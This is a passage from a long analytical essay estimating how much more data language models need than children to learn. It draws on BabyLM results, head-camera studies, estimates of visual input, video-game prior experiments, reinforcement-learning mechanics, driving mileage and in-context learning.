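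Feng, Tan and Frank (2026), in *Baby Scale*, trained models on transcripts from 20 English-speaking families whose children wore head-mounted cameras. A GPT-2 model trained on one family's speech, on average 142,000 tokens, scored 55 percent on Zorro, a grammar test limited to words common in speech to children. When trained on all 2.8 million tokens from the 20 families, it scored 67 percent. Its EWoK score stayed at 50 percent throughout. On most tests, scores rose faster with more data when the models trained on simple dialogues that GPT-4 wrote, perhaps because the dialogues covered more varied subjects than talk at home does.

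Ordering text from easy to hard has been among the most popular ideas in every round, but it has not helped consistently. Choosing examples by their effect on the model does help, for instance by picking passages where its predictions are least certain. No image-and-text entry beat the organisers' baselines in 2024 or 2025, although the ready-made image data that entrants had to use may have limited their results.

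Training through interaction worked somewhat better. In the winning 2025 entry, a small model wrote endings to stories, and a Llama model scored them for readability, coherence and creativity. With fewer than a million tokens of this practice, the small model made gains in storytelling and entity tracking comparable to those of a model trained on 100 million. But the entry averaged 54.4 on the language tasks overall, well below GPT-BERT's 63.0. The Llama model had learned to judge stories from trillions of tokens, so the result is better evidence for the value of a good teacher than for learning from little data. Choshen and colleagues have since merged the image and interaction categories into the main ones.

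### Learning words from a child's point of view

Most of a child's first words name things the child can see, which text alone cannot convey. In 2024, Vong, Wang and colleagues trained a model on about 60 hours of video from a camera worn by one child. The model learned to give matching representations to words and images that occurred together. It could then pair words with the right objects, even in photographs unlike anything in the video. This showed that a model can learn some nouns by simple association from a small part of one child's experience.

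*Scaling cross-situational word learning on children's naturalistic experiences* (Frank, Tan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the approach with 2,441 hours of video from 48 children, or about seven months of one child's life at the paper's figure of 4,000 waking hours a year. Given the name of one of 60 common objects, the model picked the matching photograph out of four 81.6 percent of the time. But the part of the model that processed images had already trained on about 1.7 billion pictures from the internet. When that part learned only from the children's videos, the model still beat the 25 percent expected from guessing but did far worse, so learning to recognize objects from the videos was harder than learning words for objects it could already recognize.

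Much of the speech did not help with learning nouns. Only about 10 percent of utterances were automatically rated as referring to something visible at that moment. A model trained on only those utterances scored 88.8 percent, better than with the full set. A child who can tell what an adult is talking about could select the same utterances, and would then need far less speech than a learner who treats every sentence alike.

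At their first birthday, children know few of the test words, even though they have had more hours of experience than the model. They then learn very fast and overtake it. On a vocabulary test for children aged 5 to 12, the best model scored only 48 percent.

*Children, but not language models, show accelerating returns in word learning* (Frank, 2026) measured this acceleration. It used a model in which a child can say a word after hearing it enough times. If each hearing counted equally, the odds that a child says a given word would grow in proportion to age. In records of 1,841 children learning English, Norwegian or Japanese, the odds instead grew as age raised to a power between 10.6 and 13.3. At the lower value, doubling a child's age multiplies the odds by about 1,500. For GPT-2 models trained on up to 24 million words of speech to children, the power was about 1.

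Frank suggests that this acceleration could explain why children need so much less data. Older children remember and process speech better, and they use words they know to work out new ones. His evidence comes from parents' reports of what children say, so part of the acceleration may reflect children learning to talk rather than learning what words mean. If he is right, no single number describes the gap between children and models, because one-year-olds learn slowly by this measure and the advantage over models appears later and grows.

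### How many more words a model needs

After the first round, Warstadt, Mueller and colleagues (2025) wrote in *Findings of the BabyLM Challenge* that large models typically need roughly 1,000 to 10,000 times as much data as children, and still do worse than people on many tests. Like the ratios in the previous section, this ratio is based on how much text developers use, not on how much a model needs to match a child on a particular test.

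*Reading Without a Reader* (2026) uses the Pythia models to estimate how much text a model needs to learn the grammar tested by BLiMP. After about 300 billion tokens, a Pythia model with 160 million parameters scored 74 percent, and one with 410 million scored 81 percent. The paper puts this at 1,000 to 10,000 times as much text as a child hears. But GPT-2, which is similar in size to the smaller Pythia model, scored 75 percent in BabyLM after only 100 million words. Most of Pythia's training text was evidently unnecessary for that level of grammar, so the estimate is far too high.

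GPT-BERT's score rose from 81 to 86 percent when its training data grew tenfold. At that rate, it would need roughly 630 million words to reach the 90 percent of an individual adult. Bazin and colleagues cite evidence that children have adult-like grammar by age five, after hearing some 50 million words, so the model would need about 13 times as many. Matching the pooled group's 96 percent would take 10 billion words, or 200 times as many as a child hears. Both ratios are probably too low, because gains tend to shrink as scores approach the maximum, and because they don't count the model's repeated passes through the same text.

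In-context learning provides another estimate. Charpentier and colleagues cite earlier research in which the mechanism behind this ability formed only after 2.5 to 5 billion tokens, 20 to 40 times the 100 million words a child might hear by age 12. The ability only starts to appear at that point in ordinary training, and matching a child's skill would take more data.

This kind of extrapolation doesn't work for yes-or-no questions and everyday knowledge, because scores barely change across the range researchers have tested. The factor for those could be 1,000 or 100,000, or more text of the same kind might never be enough. The evidence supports a factor of roughly 10 to a few hundred for common grammar, and no measurement on a named test supports 100,000.

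The answer varies so much because some abilities depend on more repetition than others. Almost every sentence gives evidence about word order and agreement, so even 10 million words contain many examples. But text seldom states that a cup falls when someone lets go of it, because writers assume readers know this. While a child can see it happen, a model has to piece such facts together from scattered hints.

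### Whether small models can settle anything

A sceptic may doubt that this is relevant to the kind of intelligence the lab wants to build. Choosing the grammatical sentence from a pair is a narrow skill, and entrants spend months tuning models to do it. Leading systems can reason, write programs and learn from prompts, which BabyLM models can hardly do. A method that helps a model with 30 million parameters might not help one with a trillion.

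The objection is right that a high BLiMP score does not show that a model thinks like a person, and GPT-BERT's 86 percent does not indicate that the wider gap is about to close. But the lab's first premise concerns how much data a learner needs, which researchers can test on any ability that people and models share. Five-year-olds form questions correctly, while models trained on the same number of words do not, and this is a real difference in learning even if it involves no advanced reasoning. Small models also make it practical to change one thing at a time and retrain, which *Data-Efficient Language Modeling* (2026) describes as being as valuable as the leaderboard.

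Failure is harder to interpret because these models have between about 12 million and 125 million parameters, far fewer than the brain has synapses, and a much larger network might learn more from the same words. The contest also gives models only as many words as a child hears, without what children receive through their senses or inherit through evolution.

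## Whether the senses and evolution make the comparison unfair

The lab's factor leaves out the senses and evolution. If people need them to learn as they do, the gap is much smaller than a word count suggests, and the lab's second premise fails.

### How much data the eyes send

Yann LeCun, a pioneer of neural networks who was then Meta's chief AI scientist, put numbers on the sensory objection in a 2024 Harvard lecture, *Objective-Driven AI*. The two optic nerves, which carry signals from the eyes to the brain, have about 2 million fibres between them. LeCun assumed that each fibre carries 10 bytes a second (a byte is eight bits, or binary digits) and that a child is awake for 16,000 hours in the first four years. That makes

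2,000,000 × 10 × 16,000 × 3,600 = 1.15 × 10^15 bytes,

or 1.15 petabytes, which is 1,150 terabytes. For the language model he took 10 trillion training tokens at two bytes each, or 20 terabytes. A person reading eight hours a day would need 170,000 years to get through that much text, yet the child has received more than 50 times as much data through the eyes alone. By this count, a child overtakes the model after 300 waking hours, or about four weeks.

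LeCun's estimate, if correct, would reverse the lab's comparison, because the child would have more data than the model. But he does not use it to defend today's models. In the same slides, he complains that machine learning is terrible compared with human and animal learning, and he wants new kinds of model that learn from video.

The rate per fibre is the weakest number in LeCun's estimate. *Artificial Visual Information Produced by Retinal Prostheses* reviews measurements from the cells whose fibres form the optic nerve. In guinea pigs, two groups of these cells transmitted averages of 13 and 21 bits a second. In rabbits that saw flashing spots, the averages were about 2 to 3 bits a second. Human eyes may differ, and flashing spots are much simpler than a living room, but all these rates are far below LeCun's 10 bytes, or 80 bits, a second.

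The LessWrong essay corrected the estimate in 2026, using 10 bits a second per fibre and counting the second eye as adding only 20 percent, since both eyes see nearly the same scene. At the resulting 12 million bits a second, a child receives 300 terabytes over 200 million waking seconds, or roughly by age 12. Training corpora had also grown since the earlier estimate. The largest on the essay's list, at 40 trillion tokens, takes up 80 terabytes at two bytes a token, so the 12-year-old's visual data is about 4 times the size of the model's text.

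The essay also gives a ratio of 15. Much of any text is predictable from what comes before it, so the essay estimates that a token carries only about 4 bits of real information, which reduces the corpus to 20 terabytes. This ratio favours the child, because it removes the predictable part of the text but keeps most of the predictable part of vision. A child who looks at the same wall for five minutes learns almost nothing new after the first second, but the ratio counts all five minutes in full.

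LeCun has since lowered his estimate of a child's visual input. The Next Web's *A four-year-old has seen more of the world than ChatGPT* reports a talk in Paris in which he said that all the text on the internet and a four-year-old's visual input each come to about 10^14 bytes. His original formula gives the lower figure if each fibre carries one byte a second instead of ten.

### The answer depends on where someone measures

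Other researchers have estimated the flow of information at earlier and later points between the eye and behaviour. According to *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons*, Zheng and Meister estimated that each of the 6 million cones in one eye, the cells that detect colour and detail, puts out about 270 bits a second, or 1.6 billion in total. *The restless brain* says that about a million bits a second leave the retina and only about 10,000 reach the layer of the visual cortex where signals from the eyes arrive. In the Lex Fridman Podcast's *Transcript for Yann Lecun*, LeCun says his 10^15 bytes is the amount that has reached a four-year-old's visual cortex. His rate is 16,000 times the one in *The restless brain* for the same place.

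Zheng and Meister also surveyed how fast people make choices, and found a rate of only about 10 bits a second in tasks as different as typing, memorising digits and solving a Rubik's cube. *More Electrodes, Faster Minds?* (2026) explains that this rate counts only distinctions that change the outcome of a task, such as which key a typist presses but not how hard. The rate measures how fast people act, so it can't be used to estimate how much information they learn from.

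The table multiplies each rate by the same 200 million waking seconds and compares the total with the estimated 20 terabytes of information in a frontier text corpus.

| Where the rate applies | Bits a second | Total by age 12 | Compared with the text corpus |
|---|---|---|---|
| Cones of one eye (Zheng and Meister) | 1.6 billion | 40,000 terabytes | 2,000 times as much |
| Optic nerves (LeCun, 2024) | 160 million | 4,000 terabytes | 200 times as much |
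| Optic nerves (LessWrong essay) | 12 million | 300 terabytes | 15 times as much |
| Leaving the retina (*The restless brain*) | 1 million | 25 terabytes | about the same |
| Reaching the visual cortex (*The restless brain*) | 10,000 | 250 gigabytes | one eightieth |
| Choices in behaviour (Zheng and Meister) | 10 | 250 megabytes | one eighty-thousandth |

The estimates of a child's data span eight orders of magnitude, more than the gap the lab claims. Depending on which credible estimate you use, the child has either more data than the model or less.

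### Counting tokens instead of bits

In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel counts sensory input in tokens only to answer an objection. He writes that a person takes in tens to hundreds of billions of tokens by adulthood if all sensory information is included. A model trained on 10 trillion tokens would use 100 times as much data as a person who takes in 100 billion, and a model trained on 100 trillion would use 10,000 times as much as a person who takes in 10 billion. The gap is still large, but much smaller than the one he finds for text alone.

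He does not explain where the sensory figure of 10 to 100 billion tokens comes from. At 16 waking hours a day, 18 years contain about 380 million seconds, so the figure implies roughly 26 to 265 tokens a second. The LessWrong essay's 12 million bits a second equals 750,000 two-byte tokens a second, which is thousands of times more.

The two estimates disagree because they count different things. The essay counts every bit that the optic nerves transmit, while Patel assumes a number of tokens per second, each of which would have to represent at least 45,000 of those bits. That may be reasonable, since models that accept pictures often use one token for a whole patch of an image. But engineers choose the patch size, and halving the width of the patches would quadruple the number of tokens even though the child had seen nothing more.

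Neither unit measures how much information a learner can use. According to The Next Web, LeCun thinks video is redundant but still contains a lot of information about how the world works, such as how objects fall. His view is plausible for physical common sense but much less so for grammar or law. Text is also a kind of summary, in which people have already picked out what mattered in what they saw.

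Byrnes adds that frontier models train on pictures as well as text, so a count that includes a sighted person's vision should also include the model's images. None of the ratios above include those images.

### People who cannot see or hear

The intelligence of people born blind is evidence that human intelligence doesn't depend on the large amount of data that comes in through the eyes. Byrnes guesses that vision makes up more than 99 percent of the data reaching the brain, yet he notes that blind and deafblind people are about as capable as anyone else, except where the missing sense bears directly on the task. Patel makes the same argument about blind people and deaf people.

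*Lexical References to Sensory Modalities in Verbal Descriptions of People and Objects* describes Cutsforth's 1951 argument that blind people use visual words that aren't based on their own experience, and that this habit seriously impairs their thinking. Later studies weakened his claim, including one that found no difference between blind and sighted children in a word-association test.

*Early Production of Imperceptible Words by Infants and Toddlers Born Deaf* (Campbell, Davis and colleagues, 2025) reviews newer evidence that supports the same conclusion. Blind and sighted adults give virtually indistinguishable answers when asked how similar words like "sparkle" and "glimpse" are in meaning. Both groups associate blue with cold and red with hot, and the contexts in which colour words appear in ordinary language predict both groups' ratings. Deaf signers could describe 95 percent of the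 sounds that researchers played to them as vibrations. *Towards Strong Inference in Research on Embodiment* cites evidence that people born blind understand grammatically difficult sentences better than sighted people do, perhaps because brain areas that normally handle vision help with language instead.

The colour result suggests that a person can learn facts about the visible world from how other people talk about it. A model trained only on text has access to the same clues.

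Missing a sense does seem to slow children's vocabulary growth at first. Campbell and colleagues studied 36 children born blind and matched each with two sighted children with vocabularies of the same size. The blind children were 32 months old on average and the sighted children 24 months. The records for sighted children stopped at 30 months, so the difference is not an exact measure of the delay. The blind children also said fewer highly visual words, such as "blue" and "see".

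The same study includes 20 deaf children who first heard speech through cochlear implants, at an average age of 15 months. They were nearly a year older than hearing children with equal vocabularies, but the two groups did not differ significantly in how long they had been exposed to speech. The deaf children's extra months of seeing and touching things apparently did little or nothing to reduce the amount of listening they needed. The group is small, and the poorer sound of an implant may have offset some of the benefit of those months. Still, early vocabulary seems to depend mainly on exposure to language.

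Patel goes further, arguing that deaf people who rely on signing and reading take in far fewer than 200 million tokens of language, yet are fully intelligent. This argument is weaker because he gives no count and signs are words too. A deaf child of fluent signers may receive plenty of language. Most deaf children have hearing parents, who have to learn as they go if they choose to sign. Those children often get less language, and get it later, but Campbell and colleagues found that children with late access to language also said or signed fewer words.

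The evidence on people who are both deaf and blind is thinner. Campbell and colleagues excluded children with both impairments, and Byrnes cites no study. Helen Keller, the famous case, lost her sight and hearing at 19 months, learned language through touch and later earned a university degree. But she could see and hear before then, and one exceptional person can't show what is typical.

How much these cases prove depends on how much data the remaining senses supply. If Byrnes's 99 percent is right, a blind 12-year-old has received only about 3 terabytes of sensory data by the LessWrong essay's measure of vision, well below the 20 terabytes of information in the text corpus. But hearing, touch and the other senses together might add as much data as vision, according to a guess in the essay. In that case blindness would remove only half the total, and the child would still have received more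 data than the model. Neither figure comes from a careful measurement.

Blind people show that human intelligence doesn't need large amounts of visual data, but it may still need more than words. A blind child can hold a cup, feel its weight, drop it and hear it land. The child also chooses what to do and feels the result, which a model trained on a fixed body of text never does. A modest amount of that experience might be as useful for learning as a great deal of text.

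The best test would be to give a model everything a child receives and see whether it learns as much, but nobody has done this for a whole childhood. The head-camera experiments come closest, and their models learned to recognise objects poorly from the videos alone. The test is incomplete because a video includes neither touch nor the ability to act, but it gives no sign that a child's view of the world is enough to make current methods learn like a child. Byrnes makes a similar argument about driving. He says no general learning program exists that could spend the equivalent of 18 years in virtual worlds, watching videos and reading, and then learn to drive in 30 hours. If one did, he thinks somebody would have used it, because it would have been much easier than what the makers of self-driving cars did. The essay's author replied that such a program might be too large to run on a car's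 computer.

### Whether evolution did the pretraining

A language model starts from random parameters, while a newborn's brain is the product of billions of years of evolution. Some people therefore regard evolution as the human equivalent of pretraining. On this view, childhood is a short period of post-training, and comparing the words a child encounters with a model's whole corpus leaves out most of the human's training.

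Patel replies that the genome is too small to store the results of any such pretraining. Human DNA has about 3 billion base pairs, and since each one is one of four possibilities, it carries 2 bits:

3 × 10^9 × 2 bits = 6 × 10^9 bits = 750 megabytes.

Patel gives the genome's size as 3 gigabytes, which would be right if each base pair took up a full byte. The correct figure is smaller, which strengthens his case. He estimates that frontier models have about 5 trillion parameters, which at two bytes each would take up 10 terabytes, or 13,000 times the genome's capacity. *On the molecular basis of enduring memory in neurons* puts the upper limit on the brain's storage at about 62 terabytes (10^14 synapses at 5 bits each), more than 80,000 times the genome's capacity. The genome is therefore too small for evolution to have passed on a list of the brain's connection strengths.

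This argument refutes the literal version of the objection, but the genome can hold 750 megabytes, nearly six times as much information as the words a person hears. Patel's 200 million words are about 270 million tokens, or about 130 megabytes at 4 bits of information per token. Only part of the genome concerns the brain, and some of it has no known function, but a few dozen megabytes of well-chosen information could still save a learner many years of listening. A short set of instructions can also produce a very large structure if the structure is regular, as much of the brain's wiring is.

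Patel takes a position between these two. He thinks evolution probably found good hyperparameters (settings a developer fixes before training, such as how far to shift the parameters at each step) and good loss functions, while the equivalent of training the parameters still happens within a lifetime. More broadly, evolution could have provided the brain's layout, its rules for changing connections, and innate drives such as hunger and curiosity that act as training signals. A child would then start with very little knowledge but an excellent way of acquiring it.

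If that is right, the evolution objection does little to weaken the lab's case. People would still learn efficiently, and a description of how they do it would fit in less than a gigabyte. The method would also have to be general, at least for recent skills, because writing is only about 5,000 years old, too recent for people to have evolved specifically to read contracts or write software. But evolution took hundreds of millions of years to find that method, with each trial lasting a lifetime, and its eventual success doesn't mean a company can find one in a decade.

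Patel's second reply is that even pretrained models need a great deal of data to learn each new skill, which is hard to explain by their lack of an evolutionary past.

### What people know before they start a game

The genome calculation puts an upper limit on how much knowledge people can inherit, but it does not measure how much knowledge they rely on. Dubey, Agrawal and colleagues (2018) measured this in *Investigating Human Priors for Playing Video Games* by removing the clues in a video game that let people use what they already know.

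They began with a simple game in which a robot climbs ladders to reach a princess. Forty people finished it in just under a minute on average, using about 3,000 key presses. When the researchers redrew the game so that nothing looked familiar, another forty people took two minutes and 6,500 key presses. A reinforcement learning program with a built-in reward for curiosity needed about 4 million inputs for either version, because it had no prior knowledge of robots or ladders to use in the original. The human advantage fell from a factor of about 1,300 to about 600.

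The main experiment used a larger game in which the player has to collect a key and take it to a door while avoiding spikes and a pink monster. Every version of the game had the same layout and shortest route, but the clues differed. Dubey and colleagues recruited 120 people online for each version and let nobody play twice. They told the players to finish quickly but didn't tell them the goal.

| Version of the game | Minutes to finish | Deaths | Different game states visited |
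|---|---|---|---|
| Original | 1.8 | 3.3 | 3,011 |
| Ladders that need an unusual series of key presses | 3.6 | 6 | 5,942 |
| Plain coloured blocks in place of objects | 4.3 | 11.1 | 7,205 |
| Background patterns that disguise platforms and ladders | 4.7 | 10.7 | 7,031 |
| Misleading pictures, such as ice cream for spikes | 6.1 | 13.7 | 9,400 |
| Disguised platforms and ladders that all look different | 7.6 | 14.8 | 11,715 |
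| Plain blocks among many decoys | 7.7 | 20.2 | 12,232 |
| No clues about objects at all | 20 | 40 | about 27,000 |

Turning the screen on its side, so that things fell sideways, raised the time to about 3 minutes, as did reversing the arrow keys.

Specific knowledge, such as that keys open doors, mattered less than general assumptions. The two most important were that anything that stands out from its background is worth investigating, and that things that look alike behave alike. Babies also acquire these assumptions first. According to the studies that Dubey and colleagues cite, infants have a basic notion of objects by two months and group things by similarity at three to five months, but they can't rapidly recognise individual objects until about 18 to 24 months. A two-month-old has had little time to learn, so the notion of an object may well be partly innate, though the game experiment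 can't separate what people inherit from what they learn early.

Removing all the clues about objects made people about 11 times slower. The altered games may simply have been harder to look at, so the researchers checked by running the curiosity program on altered versions of the small game. It did as well as before on all but one, in which similar things no longer looked alike. That version took it almost twice as long, which makes sense because the type of network it used has an assumption about visual similarity built into its design.

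The factor of 11 probably understates how much people depend on prior knowledge. Many players quit the hardest version, even after the researchers raised the pay from $1 to $2.25, and the game had a 30-minute limit. Those who stayed still knew that things fall, that the left arrow moves a character left and that games have goals. In another version, the researchers also reversed gravity and scrambled the controls. They found it extremely hard, despite having played an earlier version hundreds of times.

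Even without their prior knowledge, though, people still appear to learn from less data than machines. The large game was too hard for the reinforcement learning programs of the time, so there is no program's score to compare with the 20 minutes. In the small game, the program needed 4 million inputs. Even if the players' number of inputs had grown 11-fold there, they would have needed about 33,000, and the program would still have needed about 120 times as many.

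Prior knowledge can also mislead people. In another small game, 30 people went straight to a princess, which ended the game, so they missed the rewards hidden in empty space. A program that moved at random collected almost four times as much reward.

### A program with human assumptions built in

Tsividis, Loula and colleagues (2021) ran the opposite experiment in *Human-Level Reinforcement Learning through Theory-Based Modeling, Exploration, and Planning*, giving a program called EMPA the assumptions that people bring. EMPA starts out assuming that a game consists of objects, that objects of the same kind behave alike, that things happen when objects touch, that some objects chase or avoid others, and that a player wins or loses when the number of some kind of object reaches zero. It then has to learn the particular game's rules by playing. It picks the set of rules that best explains what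 it has seen, uses those rules to predict the results of its moves, and deliberately brings together kinds of objects it has not yet seen touch.

The researchers compared EMPA with 300 people on 90 simple games, and 20 people played each game. Players saw only coloured blocks, so they couldn't tell a key from a monster by looking. The researchers scored learning efficiency by multiplying the share of a game's levels that a player completed by the number of levels completed per step. EMPA's efficiency was within a factor of ten of people's on 79 of the 90 games. DDQN, a standard deep reinforcement learning program that learned from scratch, was more than 100 times less efficient than people on 67 games, more than 1,000 times on 45 and more than 10,000 times on 22.

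Tsividis and colleagues say that building in human-like abilities could bring a thousandfold gain. Some people see this as proof that human efficiency comes mostly from prior knowledge, since a program with the right assumptions catches up. Byrnes thought their program, EMPA, had no bearing on the gap because the discussion was about deep learning and EMPA is not a deep learning system. Another participant replied that EMPA shows where human efficiency comes from, regardless of what kind of program it is.

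Byrnes is right that EMPA does not show how a neural network could acquire such assumptions, or whether it would learn as fast if it had them. But the reply is the better argument about whether the comparison is fair, because if the right starting assumptions are enough to match people, comparing people with a blank network mainly tests what each started with.

But some of the thousandfold gain comes from how EMPA explores and plans, not only from its assumptions. When the researchers replaced its deliberate exploration with mostly random moves, or removed parts of its planning, it failed many games, about as often as DDQN. Better ways to explore and plan are the kind of method the lab hopes to find. EMPA also had help that people did not, because it received a list of objects and their positions instead of a picture, and it described its theories in a version of the language the games were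 written in. With ten kinds of object, that language allows more than 10^37 possible games, so EMPA still had a lot to work out, but the true answer was always among the possibilities it considered. Tsividis and colleagues acknowledge that the approach might not work as well where that isn't so. They add that DDQN was never designed to learn quickly, and that people usually finish a game while such programs are still moving at random.

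### How much of the gap could disappear

Qwen 3's corpus is 180,000 times the size of Patel's 200 million tokens of language. Replacing those 200 million with his 10 to 100 billion sensory tokens cuts the factor to between 360 and 3,600, a reduction of roughly two to three orders of magnitude. Counting raw bits would remove all five orders and leave the child with more data than the model, but most of those bits probably don't matter, since people born blind do so well without the visual ones. The true reduction could also be much less than two orders if language and reasoning need only a little experience of the physical world.

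The experiment by Dubey and colleagues supports reducing the gap by about one order of magnitude to account for prior knowledge. EMPA's results would allow a reduction of up to three, but that figure also includes what the program gained from exploring and planning well. Both estimates are based on counts of steps in video games, and nobody has shown that they apply to counts of words. Learning grammar may depend either more or less on inherited assumptions than learning platform games does.

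These reductions also overlap. A child learns by watching that objects don't vanish when they go out of sight, then uses that knowledge in a video game, so subtracting both sensory data and prior knowledge removes some of the same advantage twice. A reasonable estimate is that the two objections together shrink the gap by a factor of 10 to 1,000. That would leave a factor of about 180 to 18,000, which is below the 100,000 to 1,000,000 the lab claims but still large enough to be worth working on.

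## How much data a trained model needs for a new skill

A factor of 180 to 18,000 still compares everything that people and models take in from the start. A separate comparison looks only at marginal data, the extra data a learner needs for one more skill. It grants the model its pretraining, as it grants a person a childhood, so nobody has to settle how much data a childhood contains. For a given skill and level of performance, the factor is

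marginal data(model) / marginal data(human).

The factor for marginal data, meaning the additional data needed to learn a new skill, can be very different from the factor for total data. Suppose a model pretrained on 36 trillion tokens needs 10 million more to learn a new programming language, while an adult who has taken in 200 million tokens needs 100,000 more. The factor is about 180,000 for total data but only 100 for marginal data. If the model could instead learn the language from a 50,000-token manual, the marginal factor would fall to one half, and the total factor would hardly change.

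These numbers are invented, but a model can learn a new skill in either way. Developers can train it further on data like the 10 million tokens, which changes its parameters, or a user can put material like the manual in the prompt and rely on in-context learning. Further training seems to need far more data than a person does, while in-context learning sometimes needs less.

### Teaching a skill by further training

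In *The data black hole at the center of AI*, Patel argues that the data-efficiency gap between humans and models persists after pretraining. He writes that each skill AI companies want to add takes at least hundreds of human experts, who produce example solutions, grading guides and explanations of their reasoning. The data suppliers Mercor and Surge advertise for people to turn old documents into polished Word files and for lawyers to write realistic securities filings. Patel says that a pretrained model, unlike an educated adult, needs "100 different professors" to learn a new programming language.

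Patel doesn't say how many examples any particular skill required, and companies may hire more experts than they need. The model also has to serve millions of users, so its training has to cover cases that one employee might never meet. These explanations fit another of his examples less well. *The next big breakthrough will be AIs learning on the job* describes the model that suggests edits in the coding tool Cursor and keeps training on what users do. It learns only which edits people accept, from more than 400 million requests a day. He knows of no model that learns different things for different users this way, because one user's session is too little data to train a model, even though it may be plenty for a person to learn from.

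Patel's comparison with robots is less fair. A person can learn to operate an unfamiliar robot arm by remote control within hours, while millions of hours of recorded demonstrations have not taught AI models to do complex, open-ended work with one. But the person already knows how to see and handle objects and has to learn only the controls, whereas the model also has to learn how to handle them.

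### How a reinforcement learning update works

Developers add many skills through reinforcement learning, and the way it works helps explain why it takes so much practice. In simplified form, one update with GRPO, the common method mentioned earlier, has five steps:

1. The developer picks a task that a program can check, such as writing code that passes a set of tests.
2. The model makes many attempts. They differ because the software picks each token at random, according to the model's probabilities.
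3. The checking program gives each attempt a reward, for example 1 for success and 0 for failure.
4. The training program subtracts the group's average reward from each reward and divides the result by the standard deviation, which measures how much the rewards vary. If 100 of 1,000 attempts succeed, the average is 0.1 and the standard deviation is 0.3. Each success then gets (1 − 0.1) / 0.3 = 3, and each failure gets (0 − 0.1) / 0.3 = −0.33.
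5. Gradient descent makes the tokens in successful attempts more likely and the tokens in failed attempts less likely, in proportion to these numbers.

The last step, updating the model, wastes most of the information in an attempt. A successful attempt may run to thousands of tokens and include mistakes that didn't affect the result, but the update reinforces every token equally. A failed attempt may have been right until its last line. Training can separate useful steps from useless ones only by averaging over many attempts, while a student who gets a problem wrong can often find the faulty line and correct it.

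A pass-or-fail result carries at most one bit of information, and less when the outcome is predictable. It carries about 0.47 bits if one attempt in ten succeeds and 0.01 bits if one in a thousand does. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models* estimates that training on the longest chains of reasoning provides less than 1 bit per 10,000 tokens. If ordinary text provides 4 bits per token, as estimated earlier, pretraining provides at least 40,000 times as much information per token.

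A pass-or-fail reward provides less information per token on longer tasks. METR, which tests how long a task AI models can complete, let OpenAI's o3 use about 16 million tokens on each task in one of its test suites. If a training attempt used that many tokens, the reward would provide at most one bit of information for all of them.

But the one bit from a test, which shows whether the answer works, is more valuable than most bits in a web page, which concern wording and incidental facts. Patel sees this as an advantage because an update that changes only what improves the result is less likely to overwrite other things the model knows.

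The method also can't improve a model when every attempt in a group fails, because every reward then equals the average. If a model succeeds on average once in a thousand attempts, a group of 1,000 has a 37 percent chance of containing no successes. Patel attributes the demand for expert examples to this problem, because the examples make success common enough for reinforcement learning to start working.

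He estimates that a model makes hundreds to thousands of attempts per problem, while a student makes one or two, so the model makes roughly 50 to several thousand times as many. That is close to Asher Spector's "thousands of times" for teaching a model a new task, and well below 100,000. Models also practise on more problems than a student does, which would raise the factor, but nobody has published a comparison of how much practice each needs to reach the same level in the same skill.

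### Learning to drive

Driving is the most popular example of the gap. Patel says a teenager can learn to drive with about 20 hours of practice. By mid-2026, Waymo's cars had driven themselves about 200 million miles on public roads, and Tesla's software had driven customers' cars about 10 billion miles with a person supervising.

At an average of 30 miles an hour, 20 hours of practice covers 600 miles. The table converts the companies' miles to hours at the same speed. Its last column adds the teenager's 16 years of earlier experience, or about 93,000 hours at 16 waking hours a day.

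| Fleet | Hours of driving | Compared with 20 hours of practice | Compared with practice plus 16 years of life |
|---|---|---|---|
| Waymo, 200 million miles | 6.7 million | 330,000 times as much | 71 times as much |
| Tesla, 10 billion miles | 333 million | 17 million times as much | 3,600 times as much |

Patel says a gap of at least three to four orders of magnitude remains after counting the 16 years. These mileages support his estimate for Tesla, but Waymo's gap is only about two orders of magnitude.

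Neither ratio measures how much data the software needed. The cars drove many of those miles after they could already drive well, and most miles on a familiar road contain little new information. The table also leaves out both companies' training in simulators. The two learners may also not end up equally good at driving.

Some defenders of current methods argue that carmakers use so much data because their models are small, and that a larger model would learn to drive from far less. Larger models generally need less data to reach a given loss, but the model that steers a car has to fit in the car's onboard computer. Tesla's Hardware 4 computer has 16 gigabytes of memory, enough for about 32 billion parameters at four bits each if it stored nothing else. The brain has roughly 150 trillion synapses, almost 5,000 times that number.

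This explanation plausibly accounts for part of the gap, but it applies only to the model that runs in the car. A company could test it by training a much larger model in a data centre and seeing whether that model learned to drive from a few hundred hours on the road. If it did, that would be strong evidence against the lab's claim, even if the model were too big to install in a car.

### Learning from the prompt

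In-context learning makes the marginal gap look much smaller. A frontier model can often use an unfamiliar programming interface after reading its documentation once, or follow a software team's conventions after seeing some of its code. In the forum thread *The sample efficiency black hole* (2026), the commenter orbital-decay argues that this is the direct equivalent of human learning, and that it teaches models new programming languages "just fine" from a few samples. This claim and Patel's claim about the hundred professors can both be accurate, because a model may be able to write in a new language with the manual in its prompt, yet need extensive training to write it fluently without the manual.

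The ability comes from attention, the part of a model that lets it use earlier tokens when it predicts the next one. As the model reads a prompt, it computes a set of numbers for each token and keeps them in memory. These numbers affect how it processes later tokens, so an example at the start of a prompt can change how the model handles a problem at the end without changing any parameters.

Patel works out how much memory this takes in Llama 3 70B, a Meta model with 70 billion parameters. Each token of context adds 320 kilobytes. In pretraining, by contrast, the model stored what it learned from 15 trillion tokens in its parameters, which comes to

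70 billion × 16 bits / 15 trillion = 0.075 bits per token.

The difference is a factor of about 35 million. This is a ratio of storage space, not of how much the model learns, but it helps explain why one example can have a large effect in a prompt but almost none in pretraining.

It also shows why a prompt can't keep growing forever. At 320 kilobytes a token, a context of a million tokens takes up 320 gigabytes, more than twice as much as the model's parameters. People often say that new employees take six months to become productive. At Patel's rate of 2,000 words an hour, six months of eight-hour working days contain about 2 million words, or 2.8 million tokens. That might be feasible with newer designs that use less memory per token. The same six months of video would take far more, about a billion tokens at Patel's figure of about a million an hour. Models also tend to perform worse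 as a context gets longer. Anthropic's chief executive, Dario Amodei, told Patel that this can happen when developers train a model on shorter contexts than its users need.

Using a manual in context doesn't change the model's parameters, so the user has to supply it again in the next session. A model can write notes for later sessions, which works well for facts and rules. Patel doubts that this works for skills, and compares it to a saxophone class in which each student tries the instrument once and leaves written advice for the next beginner.

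### Unfamiliar games

The most careful comparisons of in-context learning in people and models come from the ARC-AGI tests, which the researcher François Chollet designed to measure how efficiently a learner picks up something new. In the first two versions, the test-taker sees a few pairs of coloured grids, works out how the first grid in each pair was changed into the second, and makes the same change to another grid. OpenAI's GPT-6.2 scored 98.5 percent on the first version and 95.8 percent on the second, according to *Results*, the leaderboard of ARC Prize, the foundation that runs the tests.

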